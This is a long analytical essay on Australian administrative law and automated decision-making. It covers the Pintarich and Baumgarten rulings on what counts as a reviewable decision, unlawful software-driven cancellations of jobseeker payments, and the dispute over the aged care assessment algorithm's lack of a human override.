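Suppose a program compares two sets of records, calculates a $3,000 debt and sends a demand that no official sees. If the mental-process test applied to the ADJR Act, the recipient would have no decision to challenge under that Act. She could respond that the Act lists making a "demand" among its examples of a decision, and that the majority in *Pintarich* were not interpreting the Act. She could instead seek review under section 39B of the Judiciary Act.

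But if nobody reached a conclusion, nobody formed the opinion that the law requires before officials demand repayment of a welfare debt, and the demand is invalid. The agency could reply that officials reached the conclusion in advance, when they approved the program's rules. That is plausible when the rules leave nothing to judgment, as with a fixed fee for a late form, but much harder to defend when an official must be satisfied about one person's circumstances.

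Suppose an officer picks the wrong template and sends the woman with the café job a letter cancelling her $3,000 debt, and she spends the money she had saved to pay it. Under the majority's test, the agency could withdraw the letter if it proved that the officer had not decided to cancel the debt. Kerr J would probably treat the letter as binding on the agency if the officer had authority to cancel the debt and nothing had alerted the woman to the mistake.

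The majority's test should also help her when the letter overstates her debt. If the officer concluded that she owed $400 but the template printed $3,000, there would be no decision that she owed $3,000. But she would seldom discover the error, because only the agency knows what the officer thought. The agency has a reason to investigate when an error costs it money, while the recipient of an inflated demand may just pay. The rule is therefore likely to favour the government, even though it treats both errors alike.

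If software rejects a man's application for a payment and no official looks at it, then on the majority's test the agency has not refused him, and his application is still waiting for a decision. He could ask a court to order the agency to decide it, and that might get him the human consideration he needs.

He would lose more if the lack of a decision kept him out of the Tribunal, which could itself grant him the payment. *Polo* may help him, because the court in that case was willing to find an implied refusal so that the disappointed applicant could seek review. The majority in *Pintarich* left that reasoning intact. But the shire in *Polo* had consciously approved the rival application, whereas no official thought about the man's application at all.

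### What critics made of it

Most academic responses before 2026 were critical. Ng and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Deliberation and automation*, argued for a flexible, modern interpretation of existing principles, or new principles if necessary. They thought the majority's narrow idea of a decision gave too little weight to people's ability to challenge unlawful government action. This criticism applies better to what later courts might do with the test than to the result in *Pintarich*, where the taxpayer did get a court to review the 2016 decision.

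In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) called the High Court's refusal to hear the appeal a missed opportunity. She disputed the view that the situation would rarely arise, citing a journalist's 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions that let computers make decisions for officials at 11 federal agencies. The count shows how widespread automation had become but is weaker evidence of how common faulty template letters are, because many of these provisions treat the computer's output as an official's decision.

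Huggins's later article identified a gap that affects template letters more directly. Under the majority's approach, an official must actively think about a matter to make a discretionary decision, but no rule requires officials to check what a computer sends in their name. Celantano's failure to read the letter thus helped the tax office in court. A duty to read such letters would not have changed the legal test, but it might have prevented the dispute.

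Huggins also thought the majority's reasoning had implications well beyond section 8AAG, despite its narrow framing. She repeated Ng et al.'s warning that it gave agencies a "perverse incentive" to automate decisions fully and so avoid judicial review. This would be risky in court, since an agency that denies making a decision may also be admitting that it never properly used its power. But, as Robodebt showed, most people pay without going to court, so an agency could benefit from an automated demand that would not survive a legal challenge.

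Tax specialists were more concerned with how the tax office had behaved. The Tax Institute published a comment arguing that the question of whether there had been a decision was "intellectually engaging" but of no practical use in running a modern tax system, and that the tax office should treat itself as bound by its letters in such circumstances. In the Senate, Eric Abetz asked officials what they would do to reassure taxpayers. Huggins reports that Neil Olesen, a senior tax official, agreed that the episode did not look good and said the tax office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

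The majority's result is easier to defend than its test. Parliament allowed the tax office to cancel interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions existed, and nobody had considered them when the letter went out. If a misprinted letter could cancel the interest, a clerical error could do what Parliament had reserved for a considered judgment. The majority said this might be a further reason to reject Pintarich's case, but did not decide the point. Kerr J replied that the conditions were so broad that nothing in the letter would have made a reader doubt it. This is a good reason not to blame Pintarich for relying on the letter, but it does not show that anyone had exercised the power to cancel the interest.

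Woellner conceded that the tax office's position may have been "technically correct" but thought it harsh, because the tax office had caused the problem and Pintarich, as far as the judgment shows, had not contributed to it. The tax office could have put this right without losing the legal argument, because section 8AAG allowed it to cancel interest whenever that was "otherwise appropriate". In 2015 or 2016, an official could have considered the request properly and given Pintarich what the letter had led him to expect.

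## A later ruling that looks at how a communication appears from outside

In *Pintarich*, the tax office avoided the effect of its own letter by showing what its official had been thinking. In February 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, the federal regulator of harmful online material, made a similar argument before a different Full Federal Court and lost. The Commissioner's staff had contacted the social media platform X about a woman's post, and X had hidden it. The Commissioner argued that the official involved had only made an informal request, so there was no decision for a tribunal to review.

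Lawyers have considered this case's relevance to automated decisions, even though no computer made a decision in it, because the judges gave more weight to what the official's message conveyed than to what she meant by it.

### The request to X

Under section 88 of the Online Safety Act 2021, the Commissioner can give a platform a removal notice for material that amounts to cyber abuse of an Australian adult. The platform must take all reasonable steps to remove the material, normally within 24 hours, and risks a penalty if it does not. Section 220 lets the person who posted the material ask the Tribunal to review the decision to give the notice.

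The Commissioner's staff rarely used this power. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), they gave three or four such notices in a year but sent a few hundred "complaint alerts". In an alert, they told a platform that a post might break the platform's own terms of service.

Celine Baumgarten published a post on X and Instagram in late May 2024, and someone complained to the Commissioner about it. The official who handled the complaint, Samantha Caruana, concluded that the post was not cyber abuse as the Act defines it, because the element of intent to cause serious harm was missing. She also had no delegated authority to give a removal notice. On 3 June she sent X a complaint alert.

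X offered officials a general portal for asking whether a post broke its rules, and a Legal Requests Portal for demands with legal backing, such as court orders. Caruana used the Legal Requests Portal, where she affirmed that she had any legal authority she needed. She entered section 7 of the Act as the legal basis for her request, although she thought the post did not meet the definition in that section. She wrote in the alert that the post might violate X's policies, but she began it by describing the Commissioner's responsibility for "ensuring the rapid removal" of cyber abuse.

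X hid the post from Australian users 73 minutes later. It told Baumgarten that it had acted "to comply with X's obligations under Australia's local laws". Instagram left the post up. X restored the post in August, two months after Baumgarten applied to the Tribunal, and told the Commissioner that withholding it had been an error.

Caruana had not kept a copy of what she typed into the form, so the Tribunal had to reconstruct it from her evidence, some screenshots and a copy from X's lawyer that was not entirely accurate.

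### The argument that nobody had decided

The Commissioner accepted that she had no power to make X remove the post, so if the alert was a removal notice, it was invalid and the Tribunal would set it aside. She therefore had to show that it was not a removal notice.

In the *Applicants submissions* to the court, eSafety's lawyers argued that "there was never any decision to give a removal notice". They relied on the mental-process test from *Semunigus* and *Pintarich*. Caruana's only conclusion about section 88 was that it did not apply.

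The Administrative Review Tribunal had already rejected this argument in *Baumgarten and eSafety Commissioner* (2025), one of the first rulings of its new Guidance and Appeals Panel. Kyrou, who led the panel, asked whether the Commissioner had decided to give X a notice, and whether that notice, judged by its objective features, amounted to a removal notice. He found it implausible that the alert was merely a tip about X's terms of service, since the general portal existed for that purpose. Another of the Commissioner's officers had agreed in evidence that staff knew they could not legally force the removal but wanted the alert to achieve it.

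Kyrou also pointed out that the Commissioner's argument led to an odd result, in which Baumgarten could have gone to the Tribunal if the Commissioner had acted within her powers but not if she had acted outside them.

### The warehouse licence

The panel relied on *Collector of Customs (NSW) v Brian Lawlor Automotive*, a 1979 decision of the Full Federal Court. The Collector had revoked a company's licence to run a customs warehouse on the ground that the company was not a fit and proper person to hold it. The company argued that the Customs Act contained no general power to revoke such a licence.

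That reply was right, but it created a difficulty for the company. The AAT could review decisions made in the exercise of statutory powers. If there was no power to revoke, arguably there was no such decision, and the AAT had nothing to review.

Brennan J, then the AAT's President, rejected that conclusion. He wrote that a decision "is a fact, to be distinguished from its legal consequences". The Collector had revoked the licence in fact, and the AAT could set the revocation aside because the Collector had no power to revoke it. In Brennan J's view, it was enough that the Collector had intended to exercise a power he believed he had.

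The Collector appealed and lost by two judges to one. Bowen CJ and Smithers J accepted Brennan J's distinction but would not make the official's intention the test. Bowen CJ reasoned that an intention test would raise a false issue and make the person affected prove what an official had believed. He thought the objective facts would usually show which power an official had purported to use. An unlawful decision can harm people until somebody withdraws it or sets it aside, and he believed Parliament wanted them to have a simple remedy. Smithers J added that otherwise the AAT would lose "those decisions most in need of review".

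Deane J dissented. He thought the AAT had no jurisdiction to set aside a revocation on the ground that no power to revoke existed.

The Collector in *Lawlor* believed he was using the Customs Act, whereas Caruana believed she was not using section 88. The Tribunal and the court therefore had to take the principle a step further than the 1979 judges had needed to.

### From state of mind to outward expression

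An intermediate step came in *Amir v Director of Professional Services Review* (2022), a dispute about a review of services that Dr Amir had provided under Medicare. The Director told her staff by internal email that she had decided to hold the review, and notified Dr Amir later. Whether she had kept to the statutory timetable depended on which of these events was the decision.

The trial judge and the Full Court both chose the notification. The trial judge wrote that the focus was "not on a decision-maker's mental state" but on its outward expression in a final form, and the Full Court endorsed this.

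*Amir* did not abolish the mental-process test. As in *Semunigus*, a person had reached a conclusion, and the parties disagreed only about when that conclusion became a decision. By looking for the outward expression of a state of mind, the judges assumed that one existed.

### How the Full Court reasoned

Mortimer CJ and Beach J, in a joint judgment, and Horan J, writing separately, dismissed the Commissioner's appeal on 18 February 2026.

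They had no doubt that Caruana had made some decision, because she had gone through a mental process and acted on it by contacting X. The disagreement was over whether this was a decision to give a removal notice. Relying on *Lawlor*, the joint judgment held that an official's intention "is not determinative", because a purported exercise of power may be enough for a decision in fact.

"Purported" usually describes an official who claims to be using a power. O'Donovan, a deputy president on the Tribunal panel, had pointed to a secondary meaning of the word, which is to imply or convey something. On that meaning, Caruana could purport to give a removal notice without intending to, if her message appeared to give one. Horan J agreed that it was unnecessary to show she had intended to use section 88.

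The joint judgment then treated the recipient's perspective as "a legitimate consideration". The Tribunal could consider which portal Caruana chose, the language she used, and how X reacted. It could also consider what she intended, but her intention was not decisive.

Mortimer CJ and Beach J explained this by pointing to the purpose of merits review, which "is not about validity". It gives someone affected by an official decision a chance to get a different practical result. The alert had prevented Baumgarten from communicating through her post, whatever Caruana had called it.

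The ruling is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. The appeal was limited to questions of law, so the judges decided only that the Tribunal could lawfully conclude, on the facts it had found, that the alert was a removal notice. The Commissioner's barrister had also agreed that the judges should look at the communication objectively and in context, so nobody defended a purely subjective test.

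Horan J had "serious doubts" that the alert could have been a valid notice. Caruana had not mentioned section 88 or told X exactly what it had to do within 24 hours. The judge treated these mainly as questions about legal effect, which did not prevent the Tribunal from reviewing the decision.

The law firm Moray & Agnew saw a danger in this. If the alert was a removal notice, X might have broken the law by restoring the post, and Instagram by never taking it down. The joint judgment offers some reassurance but did not settle the question. The judges thought that the Commissioner might well be unable to enforce a notice given without meeting the statutory preconditions, even though the Tribunal could review it. The Tribunal's findings also concerned only the message to X.

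### What the judges said about *Pintarich*

The Full Court did not overrule *Pintarich*. Mortimer CJ and Beach J dealt with it in a few sentences. They noted that Kerr J, in dissent, had discussed "interesting future scenarios" in which a decision might not require human mental processes, and said they did not need to discuss them. They found nothing in the relevant part of the majority's reasons "directly inconsistent" with their own.

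Horan J gave fuller reasons for treating the cases differently. He cited the *Pintarich* majority, *Semunigus* and *Amir* to support his finding that Caruana had made a decision, whereas the tax official had made none about Pintarich's interest. He applied the mental-process test and held that Caruana had met it.

He also explained that the two people needed different things from the law:

| | *Pintarich* (2018) | *Baumgarten* (2026) |
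|---|---|---|
| What the official had decided | To allow time to pay the tax | To send X the complaint alert |
| What the message conveyed | The payment would settle tax and interest | X had to remove the post |
| What the person affected wanted | To hold the agency to the message | To have the Tribunal review it |
| What that required | A decision with legal effect | A purported decision |
| Result | No decision to cancel interest | A reviewable decision |

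A purported decision with no legal effect would not have stopped the tax office from making another decision about Pintarich's interest. Baumgarten needed only to get her case before the Tribunal, and under *Lawlor* an ineffective decision was enough for that. Horan J observed that the *Pintarich* majority had distinguished cases about whether a review body had jurisdiction.

This distinction explains why both results can stand, but it reconciles their reasoning less well. Moray & Agnew wrote that *Pintarich* "does not sit comfortably" with *Baumgarten* and that lawyers should now treat *Pintarich* with caution. Requiring an official to actually reach a conclusion comes close to making the official's intention decisive, which the 2026 judges refused to do.

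### Whether it reaches automated output

The administrative law scholar Boughey (2026) offers the most optimistic reading in *The Government is not the same as us*. She argues that agencies may no longer be able to defeat statutory rights of review by saying that an automated output involved no human mental process. If a reasonable person would take the output for an administrative decision, she writes, it may not matter that no official considered the matter.

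*Lawlor* sets two conditions. There must be a decision in fact, and it must purport to be an exercise of a statutory power. *Baumgarten* relaxed the second condition, which an automated debt notice will usually meet anyway, because anyone who reads it can see that the agency is claiming money under social security law. But the problem in *Pintarich* concerns the first condition, which Caruana met in the ordinary way, by thinking about a complaint and acting on her conclusion.

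Even so, the judges' reasons for looking at the communication from outside apply to both conditions. A person who receives a demand cannot know whether an official considered it, just as Baumgarten could not know what Caruana intended. Bowen CJ did not want people to have to prove an official's state of mind, and proving whether the official had a relevant one at all would be just as hard. O'Donovan had asked whether a reasonable recipient would have understood "that a decision had been made", which could also be asked about a computer's letter. Since the *Pintarich* majority put aside cases about review bodies, the Tribunal could accept Boughey's argument without contradicting the majority.

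Her argument is weaker for judicial review, which she also mentions. *Baumgarten* concerned the Tribunal's jurisdiction under the Online Safety Act. Horan J noted that particular statutes can displace the *Lawlor* principle even in tribunal cases, and the ADJR Act has its own wording and leading authority, *Bond*. A court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to judicial review.

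Boughey thinks *Pintarich* might have been decided the same way on an objective approach, because it may not have been reasonable for Mr Pintarich to read the letter as cancelling his interest. But all three appeal judges accepted his reading, and Horan J's explanation is more convincing. It also shows who would benefit from *Baumgarten*. If a program sends the woman with the café job a demand for $3,000, the ruling would help her argue that the Tribunal can review it. If the agency mistakenly sends her a letter cancelling the debt, going to the Tribunal would be little help, because its members would consider afresh whether she owed the money.

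Moray & Agnew wrote that it was not yet clear how courts would reconcile the two cases as agencies automate more of their work. No court appears yet to have applied *Baumgarten* to an output that no official considered. Boughey reports that Tribunal members have relied on the panel's ruling in later cases. The regulator marked the matter as finalised in its list of court cases, updated nine days after the judgment, and there appears to have been no application to the High Court.

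### A clearer label

After the Tribunal's ruling, the Commissioner's office changed its template for complaint alerts. According to eSafety, the alerts now make clearer that they are not legal notices and that platforms do not have to act on them. The office also uses more formal notifications, a statutory means of telling a platform about harmful material, when a complaint meets the legal threshold.

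The new wording may well prevent the Tribunal from reviewing future alerts. Horan J said that the result could differ if an official made clear that a message was not a removal notice and imposed no legal requirement. The rest of the message would have to be consistent with that statement, though, and sending the message through a portal reserved for legal demands would weaken the statement.

An honest request can still lead a platform to remove a post. Boughey argues that governments are never in the same position as ordinary people when they ask for something, because people respond to government authority even when no law requires it. The Commissioner claimed the same freedom to make inquiries as any citizen. Mortimer CJ and Beach J did not reach a final view on whether she had power to send the alerts, while Horan J was inclined to think that her statutory functions covered non-binding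 requests. If he is right, a person whose post disappears after a properly worded request may have no decision to challenge in the Tribunal, because the platform, not the regulator, chose to remove it.

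## Two automated schemes since the Royal Commission reported

In *Pintarich* and *Baumgarten*, judges examined what one official had concluded about one person. Since Holmes reported in July 2023, two schemes have raised similar questions on a larger scale. In one, software cancelled jobseekers' payments although no official had considered everything the law required. In the other, an algorithm has set older people's funding for care at home since November 2025, and the assessors who interview them cannot change the result.

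### How jobseekers lose a payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It penalises people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss their "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs or attending appointments. Contracted employment agencies set most of these tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides whether to reduce or cancel a payment.

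The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the framework's steps. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the agency interviews them to check that their tasks are suitable, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it considers them capable, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, a failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, a second costs two weeks', and a third ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

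Four weeks of JobSeeker Payment came to between about $1,430 and $1,670 for most recipients at 2025 rates. Those rates were already below the poverty line the Ombudsman cites for a single adult, $978 a fortnight.

Until April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act required the departmental secretary to reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. A Services Australia officer judged whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the failure, and the software applied the penalty.

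On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum said that officials could now decide against a penalty when it would have no practical effect or was not "the appropriate response to the person's failure". It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a third failure. The officers also did not consider the new question, so rewriting the code alone would not have made the decisions lawful.

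DEWR counted 964 people who lost their payments this way before it stopped the practice in July 2024. If each lost four weeks' payment, the total was around $1.5 million, a tiny sum compared with Robodebt. But these people went a month without the benefit, and the Ombudsman thought this could be catastrophic for someone in that position.

### Why the software kept the old rule

DEWR had asked for the amendment and believed it would only give existing practice a better legal basis. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said the wording was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

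Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean. It described a meeting on this and its other questions as "critically important", and the two agencies met within days. DEWR repeated that it did not expect any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman how it had reached that view.

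DEWR tested new software releases against its own business rules. These tests could show that the program did what DEWR had specified, but not that the specification matched the Act. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had checked the specification against the Act.

In the 2022 amending Act, Parliament also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023. After Holmes reported, the secretary deferred it to match the government's planned approach to automated decisions generally, so the government's response to Robodebt delayed a protection for welfare recipients that Parliament had already required.

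In August 2025 the framework still did not exist. The Ombudsman thought the secretary should have made it and revised it later if necessary.

### What DEWR knew

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement. DEWR briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November and published a note about the error the next day.

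The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to stop. He accepted that some events had slowed DEWR down, but wrote that it chose to "pass the risk of the consequences for cancellation decisions to job seekers". The software was cancelling about 36 payments a month on average, so an early pause would have cost the government very little if the lawyers had turned out to be wrong.

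Holmes's recommendation on finalising draft legal advice within three months did not mention DEWR, whose advice stayed in draft for about six months.

The Ombudsman, Anderson, says in his *Public Statement Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation* that he opened his investigation on 4 February 2025 and later widened it. His first report, that August, found that both agencies had acted contrary to law. DEWR accepted all his recommendations in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). By then it was reviewing each cancellation and, with Services Australia, had begun paying compensation.

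DEWR's technical staff had also identified, in April 2020, a fault that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but the department did not fix it until 2023. That fault and a related one affected 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties.

In a review for DEWR, the consulting firm Deloitte reported in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. According to Austaxpolicy's *Targeted Compliance Framework assurance review*, Deloitte examined whether the coded rules were traceable to law and policy.

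In September 2024 DEWR also paused the cancellation of payments to people who had not re-engaged within four weeks of a notice, after the software had wrongly cancelled another 45 payments under that power. In March 2025 it paused penalties for people who lost a job through their own behaviour, and the one-week and two-week payment reductions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), dealt with compensation and with DEWR's oversight of the employment agencies' decisions. In December 2025, DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

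### Can code exercise a discretion?

Before 2022, an officer had to judge whether a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and whether they had an excuse. The penalty then followed, and a program could apply it as well as a person. The amendment also required a decision on whether cancelling was appropriate in that person's case, but did not list what to consider.

A program that applies fixed rules can test only for circumstances that somebody thought of in advance. A programmer could add exceptions for people who attend later the same day and for people at risk of homelessness, but someone whose difficulty nobody had foreseen would still lose the payment, without anyone asking whether that was sensible. On this argument, rules cannot replace a discretion, however many exceptions they contain, and a system that cancels in every case is applying the repealed "must".

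The reply begins with section 6A of the same Act, which lets the secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. In his guide to automated decisions, the Ombudsman accepts that courts have not clearly settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. Officers also work from guidelines, and one who cancels a payment whenever a checklist is complete considers no more than a program would. Software might even be better than officers at checking every file for signs of family violence.

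This reply could defend a system designed to consider people's circumstances. It does not help DEWR, whose software still contained the 2018 rule. Section 6A identifies who is responsible for a computer's decision, but here neither a person nor a program had considered whether to cancel. The jobseeker cases therefore do not settle whether code could ever exercise a discretion.

The argument for human judgment is strongest when the result will harm someone. If a program decides only that a person should keep their payment, and refers every other case to an officer, the officer will usually be able to respond to unforeseen circumstances. The Ombudsman is more cautious, advising agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent external legal advice.

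### Cancellations resume

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promised that in 2026 it would fix known faults, rewrite guidelines and remove automated decision-making "where required by law". Officials would consider matters such as homelessness and family violence before reducing or cancelling a person's payment for failing to meet mutual obligations.

On 19 October 2026, DEWR's secretary announced that cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that DEWR had not shown how its new processes dealt with unlawful decisions. The centre, the Australian Council of Social Service and the other organisations that joined its statement all belong to the reference group that DEWR consults on the framework.

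They also said that the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause. This must include cancellations under other powers, since DEWR counted only 964 people over 27 months under the provision that the Ombudsman examined first. The larger figure suggests how many people an error in the wider system could affect.

The cancellations resumed on 26 October. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported welfare groups' fears that people could be left without money for food or rent. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) claimed that the rules still allowed cancellation "without human oversight" and that the minister, Rishworth, would not say she was confident the system was lawful.

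DEWR's promise to remove automation only "where required by law" does not necessarily contradict the first claim, because it still allows automatic cancellation under powers that give officials no choice.

### How answers become a funding level

In aged care, the dispute is about a system that gives officials no discretion. Since 1 November 2025, the health department's Integrated Assessment Tool has determined funding under Support at Home, which pays for older people's care at home. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification and another assigns a priority category.

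The algorithm that sets aged care funding is "rules-based", according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. Like Robodebt, it applies fixed rules. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that the tool combines 11 established assessment instruments, and that experts scored the answers by estimating how much support a person would need.

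In a simplified scheme, 40 points might put someone in level four and 39 in level three. Two people one point apart would then receive different amounts of care. An assessor may be sure that the person with 39 points needs more help, perhaps because of something the questions do not cover, but the score still determines the level.

The Open Forum article warns that the error in each of the 11 instruments compounds when the tool combines them. Whether it does depends on the method and the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel when scores are added, but a tendency to underestimate dementia in several instruments would not. The article's more serious criticism is the lack of studies showing how well these assessments predict the care people need.

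Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the priority algorithm repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of rapidly worsening cases. One such condition is motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

### How assessors lost the override

Early guidance from the health department had promised assessors that they could override the algorithm. An email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025. The program started on 1 November without an override. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says released emails show that officials warned the minister,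 Sam Rae, about this three days before the start.

HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reported that the government removed the function without public consultation. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, considered the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

The ban appeared in a user guide for assessors. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) said that the guide cited rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which does not mention overriding. He sits on the committee that checks such rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent assessors from changing a result.

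Scarr's discovery justifies a complaint about how the government informed Parliament, but it does not show that assessors had the power to override the algorithm. Officials need legal authority to set someone's funding. If the rules tie the classification to the algorithm's result and do not mention an override, assessors probably cannot legally override it. The Ombudsman later concluded that the law gave them no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

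### What the review figures show

People can ask the health department to review a classification. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. She wrote before the Senate voted on the issue on 2 July. She gives the department's progress up to early June 2026 but does not cite a published dataset.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
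| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Result not given | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The four listed results add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they affirmed or altered, but this was only 22 per cent of all finalised requests. The higher figure better shows how often a review succeeds when it reaches a decision. Neither figure can show how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have had a bad result.

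Requests for review came in at roughly ten times the previous monthly rate but were still rare. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review.

A review can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs. But if every answer is right and the score still understates the person's needs, a reviewer bound by the same rules may have nothing to correct. The Tribunal could face the same limit, because it has the same powers and limits as the original decision-maker. Robodebt recipients were in a stronger position at the Tribunal, because the law had never allowed DHS to prove a debt by averaging.

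### The Ombudsman and the "black box"

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and a dispute about its scope began immediately. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) said he was examining complaints about the assessment system but not the system itself. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from a charity for people with motor neurone disease, argued that this scope risked missing the central issue.

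The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described the investigation more broadly, as covering the tool's use. The commissioners wanted human oversight, understandable reasons and accessible review. They added that an automated system can produce unequal results even if it takes no account of age or other protected characteristics.

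In his report of 26 October, the Ombudsman went beyond individual complaints and found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open.

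He also found that the department had not complied with two of Holmes's recommendations. One was that people should be able to seek review, read a plain-language explanation and see the rules and algorithms behind a decision. The other was to set up a body to check such decisions, which a single department could hardly do alone.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

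MND Australia's worry proved partly right, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one. He did recommend changing the law so that assessment officials could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, whereas DEWR had accepted every recommendation in the first jobseeker report.

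### The Senate's override and the government's alternative

Senators had already voted for a similar change. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes the bill that opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced in June. According to Liao, it would let qualified assessors vary a result and require decision notices to explain how officials had used the tool. It would also let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they thought the algorithm was wrong.

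The Senate passed the bill, which the opposition, the Greens and the independent David Pocock co-sponsored, on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* says only Labor opposed it. The bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it there.

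Rae responded by promising that the government would design its own form of oversight over the winter (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government had already introduced an escalation pathway for complex cases. Assessors could change the information they had entered, but the algorithm still set the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer way to appeal.

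In August the Senate voted against automated aged care assessments altogether, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*. Like the earlier vote, this could not change the law without the House's agreement. In an interim report in November, a Senate committee repeated the call for legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

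Assessors therefore had no legal power to replace a result at the start of December 2026. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which is due in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

### The case for consistency

The health department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because many organisations carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total. Without a common method, someone's funding might depend on which assessor visited them. Assessors may also find it hard to refuse a person they have just met, and people with persuasive relatives could benefit most.

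An override could also raise costs. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the Senate's bill as helping people whose needs the tool has underestimated. If assessors mostly corrected results upwards and the budget stayed fixed, other people would wait longer. Waits were already long, with about 113,150 people awaiting an assessment in October 2025.

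But a tool that undervalues dementia will do so consistently, and the people affected will bear the consequences. Assessors also still use judgment when they decide how to record what they see and hear. If they cannot correct a bad result openly, some may adjust an answer to get the funding they think is right. That would be less consistent than a recorded override, and would hide errors that the department needs to find.

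The weight consistency deserves depends on how often the tool is wrong, which nobody has measured. The provider association Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite. Those examples are enough to justify testing the tool but too few to estimate an error rate.

Liao reports that a Senate hearing was told the algorithm had never been trialled before launch. The department responds that it ran 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 later assessments to refine the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

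The government could address much of its concern by letting assessors override the algorithm only if they give written reasons, and by checking a sample of the overrides. It would then learn whether assessors were being generous or the algorithm was missing something.

### Compared with Robodebt

Politicians and advocates soon linked the aged care tool to Robodebt. On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care", as Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reported. People with Disability Australia drew the same comparison to warn against automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme. The legal problems are different, though:

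| | Robodebt | Jobseeker penalties | Aged care tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Averaged income could not prove a debt | Software ignored a new discretion | Assessors cannot correct a bad result |
| Finding | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unreasonable administration |
| Early warnings | Officials in 2014, then Tribunal members | DEWR's outside lawyers | Assessors, families and advocates |
| Time before a pause | More than four years | 27 months | Still in use |

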